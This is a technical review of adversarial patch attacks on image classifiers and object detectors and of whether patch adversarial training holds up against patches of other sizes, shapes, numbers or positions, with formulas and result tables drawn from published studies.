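# Do models adversarially trained on image patches resist patches they were not trained on?

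## Adversarial patches and how models are trained against them

An adversarial patch is a visible region of an image, or a printed sticker in a photographed scene, with a pattern optimized to make a computer vision model fail. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known demonstration in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a widely used image classifier, labeled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, it labeled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

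Most earlier attacks on vision models changed every pixel by an amount too small to see. A patch attacker changes only a small part of the image but can put almost anything there, and can also print the patch and place it in a real scene.

The most direct defense is patch adversarial training, which trains a model on patched images and optimizes new patches against it as it learns. Researchers have used it since 2019, usually with square or rectangular patches of one fixed area. Models trained this way withstand such patches much better than ordinary models do. Whether they also withstand patches that differ in size, shape, number or position depends mainly on the patches used in training.

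### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier takes a whole image, returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest probability. An object detector also locates objects and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score.

The object detector YOLOv2 divides an image into a grid and makes five predictions per cell, each with a box, a probability that the box contains any object (the objectness score) and a score for every class. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) optimized a patch to lower the objectness score wherever a person stood. Printed at about 40 by 40 cm and held in front of the body, the patch often kept the detector from finding the person. When inserted digitally into test photographs, it reduced the share of people detected from 100% to 26%, while a patch of random noise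 reduced it to 87%. This is usually called a hiding attack, as in *DetectorGuard* (2021).

### The patch formula

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, wrote a patched image in a form that later work has kept:

x' = (1 - m) * x + m * d

Here x is the original image, with three numbers between 0 and 1 for each pixel (red, green and blue), and d is the patch content. The mask m is an array of zeros and ones with the same dimensions as the image, and the asterisk means entry-by-entry multiplication. The patch completely replaces the original pixels where the mask is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Karmon and colleagues used a 42x42 square on 299x299 images, about 2% of the pixels, and kept it off the main object.

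The mask determines the size, shape, number and position of the patches. The ones in the mask need not form a square, or even a single block. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a proposed defense against several patches at once, uses the same formula to build its test attacks.

Some researchers add the patch to the image instead of replacing pixels, and limit how far each pixel may change. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training method for detectors, sets that limit at 64 of the 255 brightness levels, so the surface underneath still shows through. The training budget therefore includes this limit as well as the patch's area, shape, number and permitted positions. These settings determine the threat set, which is all the altered versions of an image that the attacker may produce.

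### How an attacker optimizes a patch

An attacker needs a measure of how badly the model is doing. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for patch content that makes the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established it as the standard attack for faint noise spread over a whole image. For a patch it runs as follows:

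1. Fill the patch with starting values, often random ones, and paste it into the image.
2. Run the model on the result and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient, which tells for each patch value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every value inside the mask by one small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Pull any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end of it. This is the projection.
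6. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. Depending on where it starts, PGD can end at a minor local maximum, so careful evaluators run it several times, starting from different random pixels in the patch, and keep the most damaging result.

An image-specific patch, which is optimized for a single picture, can be very brittle. In an experiment that allowed patch values beyond what a screen can display, Karmon and colleagues found that shifting such a patch by one pixel brought the original label back with high confidence. To make a universal patch, which works on many images, they kept updating the same patch while placing it at a random position on a random image at each step. Brown and colleagues did much the same and added random rotation and scaling, which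 helps a printed sticker work at different distances and angles.

A universal patch is more practical for an attacker, who doesn't need to know in advance what the camera will capture, but an image-specific patch is a harder test of a defense because it only has to work on one image.

### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues also supplied the general objective for adversarial training. For patches it reads:

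min over w of E[ max over m, d of L( f((1 - m) * x + m * d; w), y ) ]

The model f has weights w, y is the correct label, L is the loss and E is the average over training images. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted mask and content that most increase the current model's loss on each image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those patched images. Training alternates between the two. After each change of weights the old patches may no longer work, so the trainer has to optimize new ones. This takes a lot of computation, and researchers are still working on ways to reduce it, for example in *IPG* (2025).

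If the loss stays small for every image in the threat set, no attack from that set can succeed. The objective does not constrain the loss on images outside the set. Within the set, robustness depends on how well training searches for attacks, and PGD finds a bad patch but is not guaranteed to find the worst one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) warned in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that a model trained on an attack that often fails to find adversarial examples will not withstand stronger attacks.

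The same objective applies to detectors once a detection loss replaces the classification loss. However, the early patch training methods were all built for classifiers. Li and colleagues point out that choosing the worst position for a patch takes much more computation when a photograph contains many objects.

### Measuring resistance

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under attack. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. An image normally counts as an error if the model gets it wrong without a patch or if any of the attacker's attempts succeeds.

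Measured robust accuracy is thus an upper estimate, and an attack that takes more steps can lower it. For one model that Rao, Stutz and Schiele trained on randomly placed patches in 2020, robust error was 16% when the attack took ten steps and 57% when it took a thousand.

Detectors are usually measured by AP50, where AP stands for average precision. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50% of the total area the two boxes cover. Lowering the confidence required to keep a box lets the detector find more of the real objects but also admits more false boxes. Average precision summarizes this trade-off by averaging the share of predicted boxes that are correct as the share of real objects found increases. In tests by Li and colleagues, an undefended Faster R-CNN detector scored an AP50 of 96.2% on clean photographs of pedestrians and 37.3% when the pedestrians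 wore patches made by the method of Thys and colleagues.

Such figures mean little unless the attack is adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is fully specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defense and is restricted only by the threat model. Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen published defenses, although the inventors of nearly all of them had tested them with attacks meant to be adaptive.

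Patch adversarial training is easier to test fairly than most defenses because it changes only the model's weights and leaves the gradients available. Running PGD directly on the trained model is therefore already an adaptive attack. But an adaptive attack limited to 8x8 squares, however strong, does not measure resistance to 16x16 squares.

### Defense against Occlusion Attacks

In *Defending against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) found that models trained on faint whole-image noise did poorly against adversarial eyeglass frames on faces and adversarial stickers on stop signs. These physical attacks all covered part of the object with a hostile pattern, so they trained models on a simple stand-in for all of them, a single optimized rectangle of fixed dimensions that could go anywhere in the image. They called the method Defense against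 Occlusion Attacks (DOA).

For every training image, DOA settles the position first and the content afterwards:

1. Slide a plain mid-grey rectangle across the image, 5 pixels at a time for faces and 2 at a time for traffic signs, and compute the loss at each stop.
2. Keep the position where the loss was highest.
3. Run PGD inside the rectangle at that position, typically for 30 or 50 steps.
4. Train the model on the resulting image with its correct label.

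Running PGD at every possible position would have been far too slow, so the search uses a plain grey rectangle. This still takes hundreds of passes through the network for one face image. Wu and colleagues also tried a shortcut in which they computed the gradient for the unaltered image, added up its squared values inside each candidate rectangle, and tried the grey rectangle only at the positions with the largest sums (30 for faces, 10 for signs). Both versions can miss the most harmful position for an optimized pattern, because it may not be the position where plain grey does the most harm.

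The face images were 224x224 pixels, and the rectangle was either 100x50 or 70x70, about 10% of the image. For 32x32 traffic signs, it was 10x5 or 7x7, about 5%. Each model trained with only one of these rectangles. Inside the rectangle, PGD could change each color value by up to 127.5 levels, which from mid-grey covers the full range from 0 to 255. Adversarial training lasted five epochs, or passes through the training images.

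### Patches that move during optimization

In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) searched for the patch's position and content together. They used 32x32 images from CIFAR10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Their patch was an 8x8 square, which covers 6.25% of the image.

They did not let the patch cover the central 10x10 pixels, where they assumed the object's essential features lie. A patch there might simply hide the object, and in their trials accuracy dropped significantly without this rule. An 8x8 patch has 625 possible positions in a 32x32 image, and 336 of them avoid the central pixels.

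The attack begins with random content at a random permitted position and takes 25 steps during training. Each step updates the content exactly as in PGD, then tests shifting the whole patch by 2 pixels up, down, left and right, and chooses the shift that raises the loss most. The patch stays where it is if no shift raises the loss or if the chosen shift would run into the central region. Another variant tests one randomly chosen direction per step. Rao and colleagues also trained two models on patches that stay in place during the attack, one with the patch always near the top left corner and one with a new random position for each image. Testing four directions takes about five times as many forward passes as leaving the patch in place, and testing one direction takes twice as many.

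Each training batch of 100 contained 50 patched and 50 clean images, and the objective included a second term, the ordinary loss on the clean images. This was meant to preserve accuracy when no patch is present. On CIFAR10, the fully location-optimized model had an error rate of 8.8% on clean images, compared with 9.7% for a normally trained model.

Rao and colleagues tested mainly with image-specific patches, while Wu and colleagues used universal patches in their sticker-style patch test, so the two studies' error rates are not directly comparable.

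| Training recipe | Image size | Patch | Patch pixels | Share of image | Permitted positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, faces | 224x224 | 100x50 or 70x70 | 5,000 or 4,900 | about 10% | anywhere |
| Wu and colleagues, signs | 32x32 | 10x5 or 7x7 | 50 or 49 | about 5% | anywhere |
| Rao and colleagues | 32x32 | 8x8 | 64 | 6.25% | outside the central 10x10 |

In both recipes, the trainer fixes the patch's area and shape in advance, and the inner maximization varies only its position and content. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that real occlusions need not be rectangular or have fixed dimensions, and eyeglass frames are neither square nor solid. Testing often has the same limits. In its main experiments, *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses one square patch in the center of each person, with sides half as long as the shorter side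 of the person's bounding box.

Attackers have used more varied forms. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists physical attacks including patches, stickers, printed clothing and projected light. An attacker who knows that a model was trained on 8x8 squares can double the patch's area, bend it into a frame, split it among several stickers or spread it over a shirt. The model was not trained on any of these.

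## When a test patch counts as unseen

A patch that looks new may still be one that the training attack could have produced. Two stickers placed close together can fit inside the square used in training, while a thin frame may not, even if it has fewer pixels than the square. It therefore helps to compare the images that the training and test attacks can produce, not just the areas of their patches.

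Let S(x) be the threat set used in training for an image x. For patches it is

S(x) = { (1 - m) * x + m * d, for every permitted mask m and content d }

Let S'(x) be the set of images that a test patch can produce from x. The patch is covered if S'(x) lies inside S(x) for every image x, and unseen otherwise.

### The inclusion rule

If S'(x) lies inside S(x) for every x, a model's worst-case robust accuracy on S' is at least as high as on S.

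To prove this, take a test image x with correct label y, and suppose the model gives the label y for every image in S(x). Every image in S'(x) also belongs to S(x), so the model gives the label y for all of those too. Each test image that counts as correct under S therefore counts as correct under S', and the share of correct images cannot be lower under S'. The worst-case loss cannot be higher under S', because the maximum over part of a set cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, use this inequality to separate "foreseen" adversaries, whose threat set lies inside the one used in training, from unforeseen ones.

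High accuracy on the training patch does not guarantee that a model will withstand an unseen patch, but it may well do so. For example, the DOA models of Wu and colleagues resisted eyeglass frames, which they had not seen in training, far better than models trained on faint noise did.

### Smaller patches inside the training patch

If a model is trained on 8x8 squares in any colors, S(x) also includes any image an attacker makes with a 5x5 square. A permitted training square that contains the smaller square can match the attacker's pattern in those 25 pixels and the original image in the other 39, which produces exactly the attacker's image.

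The construction works for any shape. When patch pixels can take any color, a test patch is covered if a single permitted training mask contains its whole mask. Otherwise the patch is unseen, because the attacker can change every pixel under it, while any permitted training mask leaves at least one of those pixels unchanged. S(x) also includes the unpatched image, since a patch may match the original pixels it covers.

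A large patch can reproduce a smaller one only if the rest of its area matches the image underneath, so its content must differ from image to image. Training with one universal patch pasted onto every image never meets this condition, so it does not cover smaller patches.

### Cases where area misleads

The eyeglass frame that Wu and colleagues used covers 6.5% of a 224x224 face image, or about 3,260 pixels, which is less than the 5,000 pixels their 100x50 training rectangle covers. The frame still counts as unseen if it is more than 100 pixels wide, because the rectangle cannot contain it. A frame that did fit would fill about 65% of the rectangle, which is a lot for a shape with two lens openings, so the real frame probably extends beyond it.

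Two 4x4 stickers cover 32 pixels in total, half as many as an 8x8 square. They are still unseen to a model trained on single 8x8 squares if they sit at opposite edges of the image, because no such square contains both. They count as seen if both fit inside one 8x8 square in a position that training allowed.

Position can matter even for a tiny patch. The training squares of Rao and colleagues stay out of the center, so they cover any 4x4 patch that also avoids it, but a single altered pixel in the center is unseen. A small shift can also make a patch unseen. The DOA search on faces moves in 5-pixel steps, so a 100x50 patch shifted by 2 pixels from one of the search positions matches none of them. But away from the image's edges, any patch of up to 96x46 pixels fits inside one of those positions, so a shift that small probably makes little practical difference.

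Color range also affects whether a patch counts as unseen. A patch with free colors is unseen to a model trained under PBCAT's limit on pixel changes, even if its size, shape and position match those used in training. Training with free colors covers every patch with a limited color range. The effect of a limit also depends on where the trainer measures it from. DOA's limit permits every color when measured from mid-grey, but it would not let a black pixel turn white if measured from the image's own pixels.

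### Six ways of being unseen

The table gives examples for a model trained on single 8x8 square patches placed outside the central 10x10 pixels of a 32x32 image. The patch pixels can take any color, except in the row on pixel content.

| What is new | Example | Why training does not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | a 10x10 square in a corner | no training square is large enough |
| Shape | a 20x2 strip along the top edge | it has only 40 pixels but is too long |
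| Number | two 4x4 stickers at opposite edges | no single square contains both |
| Position | a 4x4 square in the center | training squares never touch the center |
| Pixel content | an 8x8 square in free colors, after training limited to 64 levels | the colors go beyond the limit |
| Physical production | a printed sticker that casts a shadow | pixels outside the sticker change too |

Real attacks often differ from the training patches in several ways. A printed shirt differs from a square training patch in area, shape and how it is made, so a drop in accuracy does not show which of the three caused it.

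Researchers also use "unseen" for new pixel patterns. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), which presents a method for detecting patches, uses it for patterns held out of training. In one experiment, a detector trained on one patch pattern had to recognize nine others. Those nine are also unseen in this report's sense, because training used a fixed pattern instead of searching over all possible content. *IPG* applies "Unseen" to a second run of the same patch attack against the trained detector. New patterns from the same attack stay within the same budget, so they count as covered in this report.

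Physical patches are the hardest case to settle by inclusion. Wu and colleagues tested digital versions of physical attacks and argued that their results are a lower bound on robustness to real ones, since a real sticker must also survive printing and changes of viewpoint. This inclusion argument holds if the photograph differs from the clean one only inside a permitted mask. The condition fails if the sticker casts a shadow, changes the camera's exposure, or fills more of the picture as the camera approaches. No simple formula describes all the photographs that can result. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) proposes learning such a set from examples of altered data, using a neural network that generates variations of an image. The inclusion rule then applies to the learned set, which may still omit some real photographs.

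A stronger optimizer does not make a patch unseen. The thousand-step attack by Rao and colleagues used the same permitted masks and colors as their ten-step attack, and found more of the failures already in the threat set. If measured accuracy is lower on a patch covered by the training threat set than on the training patch itself, the attack on the training patch must have missed some failures, because true worst-case accuracy over the whole set cannot be higher than over part of it.

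### Training on the largest patch

The inclusion rule suggests a simple plan: train on the largest patch an attacker might use, and everything smaller is safe. The plan rests on four premises:

1. Every patch the model will face fits inside a permitted training patch.
2. Training finds the worst of the large patches and teaches the model to withstand them.
3. Robustness on the training images carries over to new images.
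4. The object remains recognizable behind the largest patch.

Whether a test patch fits inside the training patch depends on how far it spreads as well as on its area. A single square would have to cover the entire image to contain two small stickers in opposite corners. A trainer can avoid this by allowing several separate stickers, but must then decide how many.

Training also finds the worst patches only approximately. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) distinguish perfect attack oracles from imperfect ones. A perfect oracle either returns an altered image that the model misclassifies or confirms that the threat set contains none. With an imperfect oracle such as PGD, their guarantee covers only future attacks by the same unchanging attacker, and they warn that a different attacker might cause a much higher error rate.

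This gap matters especially for smaller patches. PGD usually starts from random content and changes every value at each step, so it is unlikely to produce a patch that matches the original image everywhere except in one small corner. Training may therefore almost never show the model the smaller patches that it formally covers. Rao and colleagues also added clean images to every batch, although these are already in the threat set. This would have been unnecessary if training on the worst patches were enough to protect the model against everything else in the set.

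Even a perfect search for attacks on the training images would not show whether the model resists attacks on new images. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal split the increase in loss between training and a new attack into a part due to the new threat set and a part due to the new images. For a covered patch, the part due to the threat set is never positive, so any increase must come from the images. Montasser and colleagues knew of no formal guarantee that adversarially trained models withstand future attacks from the threat set used in training, or even the particular attacks PGD would choose. They cited earlier experiments in which deep networks trained with common methods did not withstand such attacks.

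The last premise conflicts with the plan, because a larger patch covers more smaller ones but also hides more of the object. Wu and colleagues published examples in which a rectangle covering only about 10% of a face landed on the eyes or upper lip, and they noted that this made the face harder for people to recognize too. When a patch hides the whole object, no model can reliably name it. Worst-case accuracy on the training set is then low, and the inclusion rule guarantees only that accuracy on smaller patches is no lower. Training on such images may also lead the model to guess from the background.

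### Research on unforeseen attacks

Most general research on this problem concerns changes spread over the whole image. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) define an unforeseen attack as one that is unknown to the defense's designer and leaves the true label unchanged. They trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They scored each model's accuracy under a test attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achievable by training against that attack, averaged over six attack strengths.

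Raising the training budget, the limit on how much the noise could change each color value, improved scores on unforeseen attacks at first and then lowered them. With a limit of 1 level, the average score on six unforeseen attacks was 30.7, compared with 14.0 for a normally trained model. The average peaked at 42.3 with a limit of 4 levels and fell to 31.8 with a limit of 32. Over the same range, the score against the noise used in training rose from 46.4 to 88.1. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were fitting one kind of distortion at the expense of others. Adding a second kind of noise to training raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9. Some of the six attacks hide parts of the image behind simulated snow or fog, but none is an adversarial patch, so these results give reason for caution about larger budgets but don't measure resistance to patches.

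Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, had more success by training against a much broader threat set, which included all changes that were small by a neural network's measure of visual similarity. On the same 100 classes, their model kept 32.5% accuracy when the attacker could choose among five types of attack not used in the model's training, compared with 12.3% for the better of two models trained on ordinary noise.

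Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal pointed out that the perceptual threat set contains a large portion of the attacks used in the tests, which may explain much of this success. Laidlaw and colleagues place patch attacks outside that set because a patch can be plainly visible, so their result is no reason to expect resistance to patches.

### Bounds for attacks outside the training set

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal derived a bound for a test threat set T that contains the training set S and more. An unseen patch often overlaps with the training set without containing it, as an eyeglass frame does with a rectangle. The bound still applies if T includes both the unseen patch and the training set.

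They divide a model into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier that works from those numbers. The variation of h over T is the largest distance between the features of any two images in T(x), averaged over images x. Their theorem is

(loss on T) - (loss on S) <= c * (variation of h over T)

where c depends on how fast the classifier's output and the loss can change as the features change. If no permitted attack moves the features far, no permitted attack can raise the loss much.

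The trainer doesn't know T and can measure variation only over S. The bound is therefore useful in training only if small variation over S ensures small variation over T. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal call a function that guarantees this an expansion function. They proved that, under certain conditions, one exists for linear feature extractors when both attacks are noise of limited strength. They also showed that none exists if S contains only the original image, because variation over S is then zero whatever the model does on other images.

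Patches can produce a similar failure. Suppose training patches never touch the center of the image, and the feature extractor reads only the center. The training patches then cause no variation in its features, but a central patch can change them completely.

The linear case is more encouraging when training patches may go anywhere. An unseen patch can then be cut into k pieces that each fit inside a training patch. In a linear feature extractor, the changes caused by the pieces add up, so the whole patch can move the features at most k times as far as the worst training patch. Two distant stickers would count as two pieces, and a long frame as perhaps two or three. But neural networks are not linear, and two stickers that are harmless separately may fool a network together.

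Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal found that robust accuracy can fall sharply even when the noise is faint. A network trained on CIFAR10 with noise of up to 8 levels had 47.5% robust accuracy at that limit and 28.1% at 12 levels. When the attacker could also shift pixels slightly out of place, accuracy fell to 4.4%. Penalizing variation during training raised the 4.4% figure to 18.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.8% to 72.9%. They cautioned that their bounds can be loose and may not predict the loss under an unforeseen attack well. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) also reports that models adversarially trained at a single noise strength degrade substantially at other strengths.

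A later theorem removes the requirement that one threat set contain the other. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, compare two arbitrary attacks by how far each can move the model's logits, the raw class scores before they become probabilities:

(loss under attack 1) - (loss under attack 2) <= M * average of (D1(x) + D2(x)) + sampling error

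Here D1(x) and D2(x) are the largest distances that the two attacks can move the logits of image x, and M is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the logits. The theorem applies directly to a rectangle and an eyeglass frame, and it predicts similar losses if neither can move the logits far.

The prediction depends on how far the frame moves the logits, which a trainer who knows only the rectangle can't measure. A patch whose colors the attacker can choose freely may also move the logits so far that the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and rules nothing out. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues found that penalizing logit movement under known attacks improved resistance to several new ones, but they tested noise and other image distortions, not adversarial patches.

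## Patches larger than those used in training

The theoretical bounds may be too loose to predict how much a larger patch will reduce accuracy. The most complete measurements for patch adversarial training come from Wu and colleagues, who in 2019 tested their DOA models on square patches covering 5% to 25% of the image.

### Face recognition

The face models identify ten people in 224x224 photographs. The training rectangles covered about 10% of the image. The table gives accuracy in percent for an undefended model and four DOA models. All four DOA models were trained with 50 PGD steps, but they differ in the training rectangle and in whether training used the full position search or the gradient shortcut.

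| Share of image | Multiple of training area | Undefended | 100x50, full search | 100x50, shortcut | 70x70, full search | 70x70, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no patch | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 80.7 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 41.2 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 19.4 | 97.2 | 87.4 | 96.5 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 2 | 9.8 | 81.2 | 57.5 | 63.2 | 92.2 |
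| 25% | 2.5 | 5.8 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 44.1 | 31.3 |

Resistance extends some way past the training area. At 1.5 times that area, the two models trained with the full search were less than one point below their accuracy at the training area, while the undefended model's accuracy was 19.4%. Wu and colleagues described DOA as highly robust even when the patch covers 20% of the image, which is fair for some of the four DOA models. When the patch covered 25%, however, all four had accuracy below 45%. The 100x50 model trained with the full search lost 57 points between 20% and 25% coverage, although the side of the test square grew only from about 100 to 112 pixels. Its accuracy at 25% coverage was 24.2%, not far above the 19.0% of a model trained on faint whole-image noise.

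The ranking of the models also changes with patch size. Among those trained with the full search, the 100x50 model leads by 18 points at 20% of the image, but the 70x70 model leads by 20 points at 25%. With the gradient shortcut, the 70x70 model leads by 35 points at 20%. There is only one result for each model and size, with no spread over repeated runs, so these figures are a poor basis for preferring one rectangle to the other. They do suggest that two models that look equally good at the training size can differ widely at twice that size.

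### Traffic signs

On 32x32 images of 16 kinds of traffic sign, the training rectangles covered only about 5% of the image, so the largest of the same test patches had five times the area of the training rectangles. These DOA models were trained with 30 PGD steps.

| Share of image | Multiple of training area | Undefended | 10x5, full search | 10x5, shortcut | 7x7, full search | 7x7, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
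| 0% | no patch | 98.4 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| 5% | 1 | 75.9 | 91.5 | 86.7 | 89.0 | 90.7 |
| 10% | 2 | 58.6 | 86.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 88.4 |
| 15% | 3 | 40.7 | 76.4 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 81.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 33.1 | 68.1 | 64.9 | 66.9 | 72.3 |
| 25% | 5 | 22.5 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 58.7 |

The sign models lose accuracy gradually as patches grow. The best one, trained on 7x7 squares with the gradient shortcut, falls from 90.7% at the training area to 58.7% at about five times that area. Its accuracy never falls more than 14 points from one patch size in the table to the next. At three times their training area, the sign models still scored between 75% and 82%, whereas the face models' accuracy had collapsed by 2.5 times theirs.

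Resistance therefore does not end at a fixed multiple of the patch area used in training. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why. The sign classifier was a small network with three convolutional layers, and the face classifier was much larger. A patch covering a quarter of the image also gives the attacker 768 color values to optimize on a sign, compared with 37,632 on a face.

### The strength of the test attack

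The figures for both datasets are probably optimistic. Wu and colleagues ran the size tests with universal patches, which they placed at random positions and optimized to produce one chosen label. Apart from its larger area, this attack was weaker than the one used in training, which fits the patch and its position to each image and accepts any wrong label. A smaller patch might cause the collapse on faces if it were fitted to each image and placed well.

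The attack on signs was also less thorough than the one on faces. For faces, Wu and colleagues optimized the patch on 27 images and went through them 20 times, with 100 steps per image. For signs, they used 15 images and went through them 5 times. If every image received all its steps on every pass, a face patch received 54,000 updates and a sign patch received 7,500. This difference may explain part of the gentler decline on signs.

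### Hidden evidence and deception

A large patch can cause errors by misleading the model with its pattern or by hiding the parts of the object that the model needs. If a sticker covers the digits on a speed limit sign and the model confuses a limit of 45 with a limit of 30, the error comes from the missing digits rather than the sticker's pattern.

Covering the same region with a plain grey patch measures how much accuracy the model loses because that region is hidden. Any further loss under the adversarial patch comes from its optimized pattern. Wu and colleagues didn't report this control, so their tables don't directly show how much of each decline the pattern caused.

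The face results allow a rough estimate of the effect of hiding evidence. The test patches were universal and randomly placed, so squares of the same size hid about the same evidence from every model. When the patch covered 20% of the image, one DOA model still recognized 92.2% of the faces, so at least that many must have had enough evidence left to be recognized. Missing evidence therefore can't explain why another DOA model scored only 57.5% at this size. Either the pattern misled that model, or the model relied on features the patch hid when others were still visible.

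The same reasoning makes it unlikely that the collapse at 25% is mainly a loss of evidence. For that to be the cause, making the square 12 pixels wider would have to hide the evidence in about half of the faces. The undefended model's 5.8% accuracy also suggests that the patch was pulling predictions toward its target, because a model that had lost all the evidence and guessed evenly among ten people would be right about 10% of the time.

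The tables are less conclusive for signs. Across all eight DOA variants, including four trained with 50 PGD steps, accuracy at 25% lies between 49.7% and 58.7%. The results could be this similar because the patches hide evidence that all the models need, or because all the models are vulnerable to large patterns.

Certified defenses give some idea of how much evidence survives under a large patch. For each image, such a defense tries to prove that no patch of a given size can change the correct answer, whatever the patch's content or position. Certified accuracy is the share of images with both a correct answer and a proof. *PatchGuard* (2020), which presents one of these defenses, shows images in which a 96x96 block, about 18% of a 224x224 picture, covers the whole object and makes classification almost impossible. Certified accuracy at that patch size was still 50.7% on a ten-class task.

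With 1,000 classes, *PatchCleanser* (2021) reports certified accuracy of 46.1% for 64x64 patches and 20.5% for 112x112 patches, which cover a quarter of the image. At least a fifth of the images therefore remain recognizable under any patch of that larger size in any position. The true share may be much higher, because an image can remain recognizable even when the proof fails. The defense also kept more than 80% accuracy on unpatched images when set up for 112x112 patches.

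Rao and colleagues also found that a normally trained model's error rose with patch size. They noted that a larger patch covers more of the image and has more values to optimize. On CIFAR10 the error leveled off at around 8x8, so they chose that size for training. On the German traffic signs it fell slightly for 11x11 patches, possibly because a patch that large has little room to move while avoiding the center.

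### More attack steps at the same size

Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021) reported in *Adversarial Pixel Masking* that adversarial training of detectors does not generalize to stronger patches, meaning patches optimized for more steps. These patches were the same size as those used in training, so the training threat set already covered them.

The detector was YOLOv3, a later version of the one described earlier, fine-tuned on the pedestrian dataset INRIA. In adversarial training, every person in an image wore a square patch with sides 80% as long as the person's height or width, whichever was smaller. The attack took 30 steps. Scores are mean average precision (mAP), which is average precision averaged over object classes.

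| Test condition | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| Random noise patch | 84.9 | 95.4 |
| 10 steps | 6.0 | 90.1 |
| 30 steps | 0.5 | 77.8 |
| 50 steps | 0.0 | 67.8 |
| 100 steps | 0.0 | 48.6 |

The noise patches control for the effect of covering part of the image. They lowered the undefended detector's score by only 2.5 points, so its complete failure against optimized patches is almost entirely due to their patterns.

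Noise patches, used as a control, raised the adversarially trained detector's score above its score on unpatched images. Chiang and colleagues suspected that the detector had learned to use the patch to find people, since every person had worn one in training. Their other experiment supports this explanation. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, they trained with a single 80x80 patch at a random position, which reveals much less about where the objects are. Noise patches then lowered the trained detector's score from 51.6 to 49.4. Patches optimized for 10 steps lowered it to 45.4, and patches optimized for 30 steps lowered it to 41.9.

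Training with more attack steps gave limited protection on INRIA. A detector trained with 80 steps scored 97.6 against attacks of both 50 and 100 steps, well above its 84.0 on unpatched images, but only 67.2 against 200 steps. Testing larger patches with a weak attack could therefore make a model look robust to them when a longer attack with a training-size patch would already defeat it.

Chiang and colleagues varied the patch size when testing their own defense, a separate network trained to mask out patches before the image reaches the detector. At 50 steps, mAP was 88.6 with patches of the training size, 82.3 with patches 12.5% larger and 82.5 with patches 50% smaller. They did not run this test on the adversarially trained detector.

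The score also dropped for smaller patches. If these had the same centers as the training patches, the inclusion rule implies that the 50-step attack missed failures at the training size, so the 88.6 was too high. The six-point drop for larger patches may then understate the effect of size.

### An adversarially trained detector at three patch sizes

In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) tested an adversarially trained detector against patches of different sizes. They used it as a baseline for their own defense, SAC, which locates the patch pixels with one network, completes the patch's shape in a second step, and blacks out that region before passing the image to the detector.

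The baseline was a Faster R-CNN detector trained for ten epochs with 30 PGD steps per attack. One epoch on COCO took 32 hours on ten GPUs, so the whole run took about 13 days. Liu and colleagues said that longer training or better settings might have improved the baseline, but that they didn't have enough computing power to try.

Their test was more demanding than the one for DOA. For each of 1,000 images, they optimized a separate square patch at a random position for 200 steps, and they repeated the test three times with different positions. They used COCO and xView, a collection of overhead images. The last column of the table shows SAC's scores against patches optimized to fool only the detector, which roughly indicate the score when the patch region is hidden and the pattern is gone.

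| Dataset and patch | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Patch blacked out by SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, no patch | 49.0 | 40.2 | 49.0 |
| COCO, 75x75 | 19.8 | 23.5 | 45.7 |
| COCO, 100x100 | 14.4 | 18.6 | 45.0 |
| COCO, 125x125 | 9.9 | 13.9 | 40.7 |
| xView, no patch | 27.2 | 22.2 | 27.2 |
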